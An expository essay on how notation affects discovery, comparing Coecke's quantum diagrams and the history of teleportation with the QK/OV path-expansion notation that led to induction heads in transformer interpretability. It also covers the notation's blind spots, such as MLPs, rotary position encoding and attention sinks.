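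Coecke's reply shifts his claim from how hard the notation made the calculation to how it affected the questions people thought to ask. If the calculation took an afternoon, its difficulty can't explain a delay of sixty years, and the easier Coecke makes it look, the weaker that explanation becomes. But his reply would fit any discovery that followed quickly from a late question, so Brassard's story can't confirm it without further evidence.

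If the notation delayed the discovery, people who kept using it should also have been slow to think of related questions, and people with suitable diagrams might have discovered teleportation sooner. If Brassard is right, the question should have come out of a problem that physicists had only recently taken up, and related discoveries should have followed quickly in the old notation.

### What the discoverers remember

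The problem came from Asher Peres and William Wootters, who began working on it in 1989. They asked whether two people in different places, each with a particle in the same unknown state, could learn as much about that state by measuring separately and comparing results as they could by bringing the particles together. Their calculations suggested that separate measurements would reveal less. In *What is actually teleported?*, Peres recalls that referees typically said the paper might be correct but asked why it was interesting. *Physical Review Letters* rejected the paper and published it in 1991 only after an appeal.

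Brassard invited Wootters to Montreal in autumn 1992 to talk about the paper, and paid for Charles Bennett of IBM and Claude Crépeau to attend. In the account Liss and Mor print, Bennett asked what difference it would make if the two people shared an entangled pair, and Wootters didn't know. The group discussed it in Brassard's office, and by the next morning they had worked out that one person could teleport a particle's state to the other, who could then measure both states together.

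Bennett tells the story differently in some details in an interview with De (2018), *Classical chat with a quantum information pioneer*. He remembers making the suggestion "almost as a joke" during the discussion after the talk. Someone, probably Crépeau, proposed measuring the relation between the unknown particle and one of the entangled ones. Bennett recognised this from physics lectures as testing whether two particles form a singlet or a triplet (standard names for joint states of two spins). Several of them worked out the rest on their way home.

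Even in 1992, nobody asked whether teleportation was possible. Brassard says he and his colleagues found it so quickly "because none of us was trying to achieve this obviously impossible task", and in an interview with CWI (2022), a Dutch research institute, he called the discovery "pure serendipity". They were asking whether entanglement would help with a different task. Bennett had good reason to consider entanglement, because he and Stephen Wiesner had just published superdense coding, a method that uses an entangled pair to send two ordinary bits in one qubit. The obvious reason teleportation seemed impossible is physical, since nobody can find out an unknown state by measuring it, whatever notation they use.

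One detail does favour Coecke. Lindley (2025), in *Quantum Milestones, 1993*, reports that the group at first saw their procedure only as a solution to Peres and Wootters's problem, and needed further thought to understand why it worked and to realise how unexpected it was. If they had drawn the procedure as a wire being pulled straight, they might have noticed sooner that it moved any state. But they lost days at most, since they submitted the paper within eleven days of inviting Peres to join them.

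A related discovery came just as fast. One Friday, Crépeau emailed Peres to ask what would happen if Alice's particle were itself entangled with another one far away. Peres jumped up in the middle of dinner, ran to his computer and typed "mais oui". The answer was entanglement swapping, in which two particles that have never interacted become entangled. It is now one of Coecke's standard examples of what the diagrams make easy.

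The six also drew diagrams, with solid lines for ordinary bits, dashed lines for entangled pairs and wavy lines for particles in transit. They inserted the teleportation diagram into the one for superdense coding to prove that Alice must send at least two bits. If fewer were enough, Bob could guess her message before it arrived with better than a one in four chance, and by repeating this Alice and Bob could send signals faster than light. The usual notation evidently did not stop the six from thinking in pictures when pictures were useful.

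Suitable diagrams had existed for two decades before teleportation was discovered. *High schoolers excel at Oxford quantum course using pictorial mathematics* (Coecke, Kissinger and colleagues, 2026) traces its diagrams back to Penrose's tensor diagrams of 1971, in which lines could already bend. Apparently nobody had used Penrose's diagrams to discover teleportation, so his notation was not enough by itself. This is a limited test, though, because most quantum physicists were not using the notation.

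### An unfashionable subject

Historians of physics describe other obstacles. Kaiser, in *Hippies Counterculture and the Quantum Revival*, explains that entanglement was still unfashionable in the 1970s. The *Physical Review* rejected most papers on the foundations of quantum theory, and textbooks hadn't caught up with the subject. A group of underemployed physicists in Berkeley kept working on it anyway and devised thought experiments in which quantum theory seemed to conflict with relativity. Other physicists discovered the no-cloning theorem while working out what was wrong with one of these experiments. Coecke's second example therefore has much the same history as his first, in that the proof was easy but someone first had to supply a reason to look for it.

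In a 2011 history of quantum information, Chen-Pang Yeang dates the breakthrough to the 1980s, when researchers turned from general-purpose quantum computers to methods for particular tasks. Yeang also argues that the field's early successes were possible partly because physicists had already developed an idealised description of entanglement for their philosophical debates. On this view, the existing formalism helped with the discovery of teleportation.

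Coecke could answer that a better notation would have made entanglement respectable much earlier. Nobody can rule that out, but his own concessions weaken it. In *Quantum picturalism* he accepts that earlier physicists had neither the evidence nor the mathematics for a formalism built around entanglement. In *Categorical Quantum Mechanics*, Abramsky and Coecke (2008) say that quantum information brought "new kinds of questions" to the theory, which is very close to Brassard's explanation. The history supports Brassard's explanation better than Coecke's.

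### What the diagrams have found since

A notation that changes which questions people ask should lead to some discoveries of its own. Coecke began drawing information flow through entangled systems informally in 2003. In 2004 he and Abramsky formalized the method using category theory, the mathematics of how processes combine. In 2008 Coecke and Ross Duncan added red and green dots for two incompatible kinds of measurement, which grew into the ZX-calculus. A reader quoted in the blog post *The pictorial formalism of quantum mechanics* (2015) asked whether any of this had led to new results, as Feynman diagrams had.

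The diagrams had led to new proofs, but the main protocols that Coecke derives with them in *Quantum picturalism*, including teleportation, entanglement swapping and a way of computing by measurement alone, were known before he drew his first diagram. Coecke, Kissinger and colleagues count roughly 300 papers that use the method, on subjects such as error correction and the simulation of quantum systems. They show how it reduces a circuit with three CNOT gates (each flips one qubit if another is 1) to a circuit with one, by merging dots of the same colour and cutting double connections between dots of different colours. Programmers use rules like these to make quantum programs smaller. This is good evidence that the diagrams save effort, but a count of papers doesn't show how many results were first found with diagrams, or whether anyone would have missed the problems without them.

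The best candidate for a new question concerns non-locality, meaning correlations between distant particles that cannot be explained by properties fixed in advance. Coecke, Bill Edwards and Robert Spekkens compared a restricted version of quantum theory, which has such correlations, with a toy theory that looks very similar but lacks them. In the diagrams, the two theories differ only in how four phases, or angles, combine. The quantum phases combine like quarter turns, so repeating one of them produces all the others, while each phase in the toy theory cancels itself when repeated. A notation general enough to describe both theories makes it natural to look for such a difference, which gives the agenda claim some support. However, Spekkens had invented the toy theory without the diagrams and was already comparing it with quantum theory.

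## How did writing attention as QK and OV matrices lead to induction heads?

Coecke's diagrams came after most of the discoveries he explains with them. In interpretability, a December 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic contained both a new way of writing attention and the paper's best-known finding, the induction head. They describe small transformers "in a new but mathematically equivalent way" and say this allowed them to make sense of the models.

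### One attention head as two matrices

The usual description of an attention head follows the order in which a computer runs it. For every token $j$, the head multiplies the stream vector $x_j$ by a matrix $W_V$ to get a "value" of 64 numbers. For the current token $i$, it multiplies each value by the attention weight $A_{ij}$ and adds them up. A second matrix, $W_O$, which is the head's own block of the large output matrix in the 2017 transformer paper, turns the total back into 768 numbers. Elhage and colleagues merge these steps:

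$$h(x)_i = W_O\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_V x_j = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\,x_j.$$

$W_O$ can move inside the sum because each $A_{ij}$ is a number. The product $W_{OV}=W_OW_V$ turns a token's vector into what the head writes when it attends to that token.

The attention weights can be rewritten in the same way. The head multiplies the current token's vector by $W_Q$ to get a "query" and every available token's vector by $W_K$ to get a "key". The score for a pair of tokens is the dot product of the query and the key (leaving out a constant scale factor), and softmax turns the scores into weights:

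$$(W_Qx_i)\cdot(W_Kx_j)=x_i^\top\,(W_Q^\top W_K)\,x_j.$$

The attention scores depend on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through their product, $W_{QK}=W_Q^\top W_K$. As Neel Nanda, who worked on the paper, explains in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), doubling $W_K$ and halving $W_Q$, or applying the same rotation to the keys and queries, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The individual numbers in a key or a query therefore have no fixed meaning, and trying to interpret them one by one would be a waste of time.

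The merged form also uses separate matrices for where a head gets its information and what it does with that information. If two later tokens attend to the same earlier token with equal weight, they receive the same vector from it.

### From layers to paths

A transformer with no layers can only use the current token to score possible next tokens. Let $t_i$ be a vector of zeros with a single 1 marking the token at position $i$, $W_E$ the embedding matrix and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix. The logits are then $W_UW_E\,t_i$, so the best the model can do is learn how often each token follows another, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

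An attention layer adds the outputs of its heads to the stream before the unembedding:

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U\Big(W_Et_i+\sum_h\sum_j A^h_{ij}\,W^h_{OV}W_E\,t_j\Big).$$

Elhage and colleagues multiply out the bracket, a step they call path expansion:

$$\text{logits}_i = W_UW_E\,t_i+\sum_h\sum_j A^h_{ij}\,\big(W_UW^h_{OV}W_E\big)\,t_j.$$

The formula now has one term for each route from an input token to the output. The first route goes straight through, and each of the others passes through one head. The matrix in the second bracket is the head's OV circuit. Its QK circuit is $W_E^\top W^h_{QK}W_E$, which gives the attention score for any pair of tokens. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each matrix has about 2.5 billion entries. But every entry corresponds to a pair of actual tokens, so a researcher can search for the largest entries and read them.

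The expansion holds for every text, but the attention weights $A^h_{ij}$ change from one text to the next. To study the rest of the formula separately, Elhage and colleagues freeze the attention weights by saving them from one run of the model and reusing them in a second run on the same text. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, so the contributions of different paths add up, but the attention weights must be saved again for each new text.

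### An error that the factored form predicts

In a model with one attention layer, each head can raise the score of an output token on the basis of an earlier token and the current one. For example, "keep" followed later by "in" should make "mind" more likely, and "keep" followed by "at" should do the same for "bay". The head's effect is an attention weight, which depends on "keep" and the current word, multiplied by an OV entry, which depends on "keep" and the output word. With invented numbers, the amounts that the head adds to the logits might be:

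| Current word | "mind" (OV entry 5) | "bay" (OV entry 4) |
|---|---|---|
| "in" (attention to "keep" 0.6) | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| "at" (attention to "keep" 0.4) | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The head correctly raises the scores of "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", but it also raises the scores of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". In this example, it even boosts "mind" more than "bay" after "at". Changing the numbers cannot fix this, because the two diagonals of any such table have the same product (here $3.0\times1.6=2.4\times2.0=4.8$). A head that helps both correct phrases must therefore help both wrong ones too.

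Elhage and colleagues often found such entries, which they call bugs, when they read through the expanded matrices. They did not measure how much the bugs hurt the model's predictions, and other paths might partly cancel them. A second head could also avoid the problem by handling one of the phrases separately. Still, this is good evidence for the effort claim. Someone using the ordinary description could run the model on "keep in" and notice that "bay" scored too high, but the factored form lets them explain the error and predict which other phrases will have it.

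Elhage and colleagues also used the eigenvalues of the OV circuits to show that most heads in the one-layer model copied tokens. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scale factor. A positive eigenvalue in an OV circuit means that some combination of tokens raises its own score. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, whereas the eigenvalues of 10 of the model's 12 heads were strongly skewed toward positive values. The test is imperfect because a matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive can still lower the scores of some tokens it is supposed to copy.

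A one-layer model can copy a word only where it has already learned that the word would be plausible. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Gain New Understanding From Simple AI* (2022) gives the example "Doctor Smith went to the store because Doctor". A head can learn that "Doctor" goes with common surnames, attend to "Smith" and copy it. This doesn't work for a name the model never saw in training, such as "Gigamuru".

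### What a second layer makes possible

With two attention layers, path expansion splits the logits into one term for each path through the model. One path bypasses the heads, some pass through a single head in either layer, and the rest pass through a head in each. If each layer has 12 heads, that makes $1+24+144=169$ paths. A twelve-layer model with the same number of heads per layer would have $13^{12}$ paths, or about 23 trillion, even without MLP layers. Nanda calls the full expansion a "godawful combinatorial explosion" in the AXRP interview and says that nobody should try to interpret all of it.

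Heads in the second layer can use the first layer's output in three ways, which Nanda named after the matrix that reads the output. In Q-composition, an earlier head's output affects the later head's query, and in K-composition it affects the key. Both change where the later head attends. In V-composition, it affects the value, which changes what the later head moves. The 144 paths through two heads are all V-composition. Elhage and colleagues call the pair of heads on each path a virtual attention head, because the pair behaves like one head with its own attention pattern and OV matrix.

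Q- and K-composition are easy to miss in the expansion of the logits, because they are hidden inside the attention weights. To find them, Elhage and colleagues expanded the scores as well. Suppose that a first-layer head $p$ always attends to the previous token. After the first layer, the stream at position $j$ contains a term for its own token, $W_Et_j$, and a term for the one before it, $W^p_{OV}W_Et_{j-1}$. When a second-layer head uses this stream for its keys, one of the terms in its score for positions $i$ and $j$ is

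$$t_i^\top\,\big(W_E^\top\,W_{QK}\,W^p_{OV}\,W_E\big)\,t_{j-1}.$$

This term compares the current token with the token *before* position $j$. If the matrix in brackets gives high scores to identical tokens, the head attends to whatever came after an earlier copy of the current token. In "The quick brown fox … the quick brown", the previous-token head adds information about "brown" to the stream at "fox". The later head's query at the second "brown" matches this information, so the head attends to "fox". If the head's OV circuit copies, the head raises the score of "fox" as the next token.

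This mechanism is called an induction head. A one-layer model cannot have one, because its key for "fox" depends only on "fox" and its position. With two layers, the method works for any pair of tokens, including "Doctor" and "Gigamuru", because it doesn't depend on how often one follows the other.

### Finding it in a trained model

To find out which heads worked together, Elhage and colleagues calculated a composition score for every pair of heads in a two-layer model. For K-composition it was

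$$\frac{\lVert W^{2}_{QK}W^{1}_{OV}\rVert_F}{\lVert W^{2}_{QK}\rVert_F\,\lVert W^{1}_{OV}\rVert_F}$$

minus the value expected for random matrices. The superscripts give the layer, and $\lVert M\rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squares of all the entries. The score is high if the later head's keys use directions into which the earlier head writes. Most pairs scored low. The only substantial composition seemed to be K-composition between one first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token, and several heads in the second layer.

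The researchers then looked at the attention patterns of these heads on the opening of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*. The second-layer heads often attended to earlier instances of the token that came next, for example inside the repeated name "Dursley". But they might have learned this from ordinary English, and one familiar paragraph is weak evidence. So the researchers picked tokens at random from the vocabulary and repeated the sequence three times. What the model had learned about which words go together could not help it here, but the heads still attended to the token after the previous copy of the current token.

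They also checked the weights. If the explanation is right, the matrix in the score formula above should match tokens to themselves and the OV circuit should copy them, so both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. This was true of all the induction heads, which clustered in one corner of a plot of the two measures.

Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that this might look circular, since they had chosen the heads for their high K-composition. They answer that high composition does not make eigenvalues positive. This is correct, because reversing the sign of every entry in a matrix leaves its norm unchanged but turns its positive eigenvalues negative.

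Another experiment came directly from the notation. Virtual heads exist only as terms in the expanded formula, so the researchers could not switch them off directly. Instead, they froze the attention patterns and ran the model without adding any head's output to the stream, which left only the direct path. They saved the outputs the heads would have added and put them back in the next run, which restored the paths through a single head. The difference between this run and the full model showed that the virtual heads contributed little. This fits the agenda claim, because it is hard to see why anyone would have asked about virtual heads without the formula. It also shows that notation can suggest questions about effects that turn out to be small.

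### Did the algebra or the attention displays come first?

The paper introduces the algebra before induction heads, but papers often don't follow the order of discovery. Its contribution statement credits Chris Olah with both the framework's foundational ideas and the discovery of induction heads, but doesn't date either. According to the statement, the analysis of the small models drew heavily on earlier experiments, such as Catherine Olsson's careful characterisation of dozens of neurons and attention heads.

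One remark supports the view that the algebra led to induction heads. When discussing circularity, Elhage and colleagues say that they originally looked at these heads "because they had larger than random chance K-composition". In this model, then, they calculated K-composition from the formulas before they looked closely at the heads, but someone may already have seen the pattern in an earlier model.

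The pattern is visible without algebra. Elhage and colleagues suggest that readers who try the interactive display may already have guessed what the heads do. A later Alignment Forum study, *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, first looked at attention patterns on "Mrs. Dursley, Mr. Dursley, Dudley Dursley". Two heads stood out, but they were much easier to spot because people by then knew what to look for.

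Researchers had been visualizing transformers' attention patterns since 2017, apparently without describing induction heads. This may be partly because much of their work was on BERT, which was trained to fill in missing words rather than continue text. Elhage and colleagues think the biggest difference was that they wanted to explain the whole computation, while earlier researchers wanted to describe attention patterns.

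How researchers labelled attention displays may also have played a part. In the follow-up paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) recall older pictures of translation models whose attention looks somewhat similar in retrospect. Suppose a model is translating "the fox" as "le renard". The usual picture labels each row with the word the model is producing, so the row "renard" points to "fox", like a dictionary entry. But when the model chooses "renard", the latest word it has received is "le". If the same row were labelled "le", it would point to "fox" as the word after "the", which is much closer to what an induction head does. This is a rare case where only the notation changes. However, Olsson and colleagues only say, with hindsight, that the usual labels slightly obscure the similarity.

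The attention displays alone do not explain how an induction head works. The previous-token head looks unremarkable in a display, which doesn't connect it to the heads that depend on it. Nanda also warns in the AXRP interview that attention patterns are easy to misread. By the later layers, the vector at a token may hold information from other tokens, and when a head's function doesn't apply, it often attends to the first token by default. The evidence is consistent with the displays revealing the behaviour and the algebra explaining it, but it doesn't settle which gave Olah the idea.

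### A bug that picked out induction

After publication, the team found that the diagram of composition scores was wrong. Their software library saved time by reordering the matrices it multiplied. This is safe for some calculations, because $AB$ and $BA$ have the same trace, as the ring-shaped tensor diagram shows, and the same eigenvalues if the matrices are square. But they do not generally have the same Frobenius norm, and the library reordered the matrices when computing that too.

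A model whose stream has only two numbers per token shows what went wrong. Let the second number identify the token and the first be spare. The previous-token head copies the second number of one token into the first number of the next:

$$W_{OV}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

An induction head takes its query from the second number and its key from the first, so that it compares the current token with the copied one:

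$$W_{QK}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_{QK}W_{OV}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_{OV}W_{QK}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both products have a trace of 1 and a norm of 1, so the wrong order does no harm. Now take a different head that reads its query and its key from the first number:

$$W_{QK}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_{QK}W_{OV}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_{OV}W_{QK}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

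The trace is 0 in both orders, but the norm falls from 1 to 0. This head's keys use what the previous-token head wrote, so the two heads do compose, and the reordered calculation misses it completely. (The library actually rearranged the four matrices $W_Q^\top$, $W_K$, $W_O$ and $W_V$, which gives the same norms in this example.)

The faulty score was high only when the later head's query used the same kind of information that the earlier head had moved. Induction heads work this way, so the bug highlighted induction and filtered out most other composition. Elhage and colleagues published a corrected diagram, in which K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also depend on another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens.

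The team had picked out the heads in this model by their K-composition. If they were using the same library at the time, the programming error made those heads easier to find. The corrected diagram suggests they would probably have found them anyway, but among more distractions. The error may also have come from the formalism. Olah, who wrote the correction, thinks the programmer may have applied the rule for eigenvalues to a quantity it does not cover.

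### The same algebra nine months earlier

In March 2021, three researchers at Google and the Swiss university EPFL had published nearly the same algebra. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, merged the query and key matrices into one and the value and output matrices into another. They wrote each layer as a sum over heads and multiplied out the layers:

$$X^L=\sum_{h_1,\dots,h_L}\big(P_{h_L}\cdots P_{h_1}\big)\,X\,\big(W_{h_1}\cdots W_{h_L}\big).$$

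Here $X$ has one row per token, $P_h$ is a head's attention pattern, and $W_h$ is its merged value and output matrix. Apart from the order of the matrices, this is the path expansion of Elhage and colleagues.

Dong and colleagues used the formula to prove that attention on its own destroys information. Without MLP layers or skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output, the vectors for different tokens rapidly become identical. Their bound on the difference between tokens after a layer is proportional to the cube of the difference before it. If the constant of proportionality is 1, a difference of 0.1 shrinks to at most 0.001 after one layer and a billionth after two. They confirmed the effect by removing skip connections from BERT and two other well-known models.

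Dong and colleagues also tested which path lengths contributed most to accuracy. They trained six-layer models to memorise random labels for 500 sentences, to sort eight letters and to find which of ten points lie on the outer boundary of the set. Then they kept only random samples of paths of a given length. Paths through a single head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, respectively, while long paths did little better than guessing. They concluded that a transformer behaves like a collection of shallow networks.

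They did not report induction heads, and their test was poorly suited to finding them. None of the tasks involved continuing a repeated sequence. An induction head needs two layers, but it would have counted as a short path and so looked like evidence for shallow networks. This is because the previous-token head affects it through the attention pattern $P$, and its own output needs to pass through only one head.

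QK and OV matrices and a sum over paths were therefore not enough to lead to the discovery. The comparison isn't perfect, because the two groups expanded the attention scores differently. Dong and colleagues wanted to know how quickly the differences between tokens disappear, so they split $X$ into a part that all the tokens share and a part in which they differ. Elhage and colleagues split it by which head had written what, because they wanted to know what each head was for.

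### Induction heads in larger models

The algebra was less useful in larger models, because path expansion cannot pass through an MLP layer. When Olsson and colleagues looked for induction heads in 34 transformers, with up to 13 billion parameters, they changed the definition to one based on behavior that the first paper had used as a test. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head had to attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raise that token's logit. This could be checked without multiplying out any weights. In the small attention-only models, scores based on the new definition agreed well with the eigenvalue measures.

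Olsson and colleagues wanted to know whether induction heads explain in-context learning, which they define as better prediction of tokens later in a text. They measured it as the difference in loss (a penalty for poor predictions) between the 50th token and the 500th. Early in training, after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, this difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 in every model with more than one layer. Induction heads appeared in the same window. The change left a visible bump in the overall loss curve, a bump Olah had first noticed in a two-layer model.

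The team then designed an experiment around K-composition. If one-layer models lack induction heads only because their keys contain nothing about the previous token, an engineer should be able to supply the missing part by hand. They replaced each key with a mixture,

$$k_j' = s\,k_j+(1-s)\,k_{j-1},$$

where the model learns a number $s$ between 0 and 1 for each head. One-layer models with these "smeared" keys did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. This is strong support for the mechanism that the algebra had identified. It is weaker evidence for the notation, since anyone who understood the mechanism in words could have thought of the same experiment.

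Switching off heads in the small attention-only models showed that nearly all in-context learning in those models came from induction heads. For the largest models, Olsson and colleagues had mainly correlational evidence, and other researchers have proposed different explanations of in-context learning. Some induction heads in the 40-layer model did more than copy. One attended to the matching word when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another was tested on made-up lists in which each line's label depended on its type, so that a month and an animal, for example, always had the label 0. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type.

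Outside researchers confirmed the basic finding, and Olsson and colleagues printed two of the reports. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the attention scores in two-layer models with idealised versions. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the performance that the model lost when he removed the previous-token head. For the induction head, a simple induction rule recovered about 65%, and another 10% when it could match two preceding tokens as well as one. The rule approximates the head well but leaves out a fair amount of what it does. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, used the behavioural definition to find likely induction heads in the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo.

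GPT-2 also appears to form induction heads in a second way. An earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and fetches its *position*. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there. This is Q-composition, because the fetched information goes into the query. The algebra distinguishes the two kinds of head, although both meet the behavioural definition of an induction head.

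Later researchers kept the division into QK and OV parts even where they did not multiply out the matrices. Singh and colleagues (2024) studied how the induction circuit forms during training. According to Demidov and Goswami's *Induction* (2024), the team trained small models to match handwritten characters with labels and held chosen steps of the computation fixed to see how the learning curve changed. They identified three parts the model has to learn: copying information forward from the previous token, matching queries to keys, and copying the label to the output. The second is the induction head's QK circuit and the third is its OV circuit, so the units of the experiment came from the notation. The additive form is also still used, for example in the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues.

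## Which transformer behaviours did the QK/OV notation leave out?

The equations behind induction heads describe a simplified transformer. Elhage and colleagues trained models without MLP layers, and their formulas also leave out layer normalization, biases and most of how a model handles position. Most real transformers have all of these parts, and several of them turned out to be involved in the attention sink, a pattern in which many heads put most of their attention on the first token of a text, whatever that token is.

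### MLP layers

Path expansion cannot pass through an MLP layer because of the curve between the layer's two matrices, $M_{in}$ and $M_{out}$. The notation does reach both sides of the curve, though. In a one-layer model, the inputs to the neurons (the numbers that pass through the curve) at token $i$ are

$$M_{in}W_E\,t_i+\sum_h\sum_j A^h_{ij}\,\big(M_{in}W^h_{OV}W_E\big)\,t_j.$$

This is the earlier formula for the logits with $M_{in}$ in place of $W_U$. After the activation function, $W_UM_{out}$ gives the effect of each neuron in the last layer on each token's logit.

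Elhage and colleagues wrote out both halves and still made little progress, because they could rarely tell what a neuron responded to. The main exceptions were neurons about 5% of the way through a model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. The difficulty of interpreting neurons therefore explains this gap better than the notation does.

Later work points the same way. In a note added in February 2023, Olah reported that other researchers had also found most neurons uninterpretable. The favoured explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, extra networks that rewrite a layer's numbers as a combination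 of a few entries from a much longer list. The progress came from training these extra networks, and a better formula for the MLP layer played little part in it. (Some of the graphs that researchers later built from such features had the opposite gap, since they took the attention patterns as given.)

### Layer normalization and biases

Layer normalization subtracts a vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Elhage and colleagues absorb all of these steps except the division into the neighbouring matrices. The division multiplies the whole vector by a single number, so they treat it as a weight on each path that varies from text to text. They say this makes paths through different layers hard to compare.

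The division has a larger effect when one number in the vector is huge. Llama, Meta's family of models, uses a simpler normalization that only rescales each vector to a fixed length. Suppose a vector has 4,096 numbers, one of which is 1,000 while the others are about 1 in size. After rescaling, the large number is about 64 and the others are about 0.06. Two vectors that share the large number therefore come out almost identical, even if all their other numbers differ.

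Sun, Canziani and colleagues found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) that one or two early layers in Llama and Qwen models, usually MLP layers, write extreme values into the residual stream at a few tokens. Later layers only add to the stream, so these values persist until a layer near the end cancels them. Until then, normalization turns these tokens into nearly constant vectors, which attention heads can use as a fixed target. This is consistent with the 2021 treatment, which is exact if the reader keeps track of the normalization divisor, but a formula that omits the divisor does not show this behaviour.

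A bias is a constant vector that a layer adds after multiplying by a matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that a model can do without biases if its vectors have an extra entry that always equals 1, and then leave them out. With the biases $b_Q$ and $b_K$ written in, an attention score is

$$(W_Qx_i+b_Q)\cdot(W_Kx_j+b_K)=x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j+b_Q^\top W_K\,x_j+c_i.$$

The last term, $c_i$, is the same for every token $j$, so it cancels in the softmax. The middle term varies with $j$, so it does affect attention. It adds the same amount to token $j$'s score whichever token is attending to it, and GPT-2 uses it to create an attention sink.

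### Position and the single QK matrix

Elhage and colleagues say little about position, because several methods of encoding it were competing at the time and would have complicated the equations. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. The 2021 models instead add a position vector $p_i$ only to the copies of the stream that produce queries and keys:

$$(x_i+p_i)^\top\,W_{QK}\,(x_j+p_j).$$

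Multiplying this out gives four terms, all with the same matrix in the middle.

Rotary encoding, which Llama uses, does not allow this. It divides the numbers in each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. If $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$, the score is

$$(R_iW_Qx_i)\cdot(R_jW_Kx_j)=x_i^\top\big(W_Q^\top R_{j-i}W_K\big)x_j.$$

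The two rotations combine into a single rotation that depends only on the distance between the tokens. The matrix in brackets takes the place of $W_{QK}$, but it is different for every distance, so a model that reads 2,048 tokens at a time has 2,048 of these matrices.

Suppose a head has only two numbers per query and key, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ leave vectors unchanged, and each step in position rotates the query or key by 90 degrees. A token compared with an identical token then gets a score proportional to 1 at distance 0, 0 at distance 1 and −1 at distance 2. The eigenvalue test from the induction work would classify this head as matching identical tokens at distance 0 and as doing the reverse at distance 2. Real models avoid such extremes by rotating different pairs of numbers at different speeds, some very slowly.

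The notation can be repaired. A rotation is a mixture of a cosine part and a sine part, so for a head with 32 pairs,

$$W_Q^\top R_{j-i}W_K=\sum_{m=1}^{32}\big(\cos(d\,\theta_m)\,C_m+\sin(d\,\theta_m)\,S_m\big),$$

where $d$ is the distance, $\theta_m$ is the speed of pair $m$, and $C_m$ and $S_m$ are fixed matrices. A researcher then has 64 matrices to read for each head, which is better than 2,048 but much less convenient than one.

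Rotary encoding also undermines the argument that single numbers in a query or key have no meaning on their own. Because it turns each pair of numbers at its own speed, applying the same rotation to all the queries and keys usually changes the scores, so the pairs have separate roles. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) cites work that traced one head's sink partly to bands of unusually large values in its queries and keys. A merged QK matrix would not show those bands directly.

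Standard attention notation can also leave out position. Sun and colleagues write queries and keys separately but omit rotary encoding from their equations "for simplicity".

### From null attention to attention sinks

Researchers had noticed attention sinks more than two years before Elhage and colleagues published. *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019) showed GPT-2's heads as a grid of small pictures, and in many of them all the attention went to the first token. It described this as a "null pattern" that appears when a head's usual pattern is absent from the text. Two months later, in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) found that on average 57% of GPT-2's attention went to the first token, and over 97% for some heads. They considered this attention uninformative and excluded it from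 the rest of their analysis.

In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, over half of the attention goes to a marker that separates passages, as Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues reported in *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019). More than 90% of the markers' own attention went to themselves and each other, so they could hardly be gathering a summary of the passage for other heads to read, a possibility the researchers had considered. From about layer 5, small changes in the attention to the marker also made almost no difference to BERT's output. Clark and colleagues suggested that attending to the marker was a "no-op", a programming term for an instruction that does nothing.

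A head can attend strongly to a token but have little effect because it copies almost nothing from it. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, tested this in BERT by merging the value and output steps into one function and measuring the length of the resulting vectors. BERT's marker tokens got large attention weights but short vectors, and the two largely cancelled out. Apart from a bias, the merged function is the OV matrix, so an early version of the notation helped to explain what attention sinks do.

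Elhage and colleagues saw the same thing in their own models. When an induction head finds no earlier copy of the current token, it attends to the first token and does nothing. They described such tokens as a "default or resting position" and, like Kobayashi's group, scaled the attention in their main displays by the size of the value vector. If a head gives 0.9 of its attention to a first token whose value vector has size 0.1, the display shows 0.09. If it gives the other 0.1 to a token whose value vector has size 2, the display shows 0.2. This scaling shows better what the head moves, but it almost hides the sink.

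Attention sinks became a subject of their own in 2023, when they caused trouble for engineers. Storing a model's numbers in 8 bits saves memory, but a few extreme values can make the rounding too coarse for the rest. *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) traced these values to attention heads that were learning to do nothing. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so training kept pushing its inputs further apart to bring some weights closer to zero.

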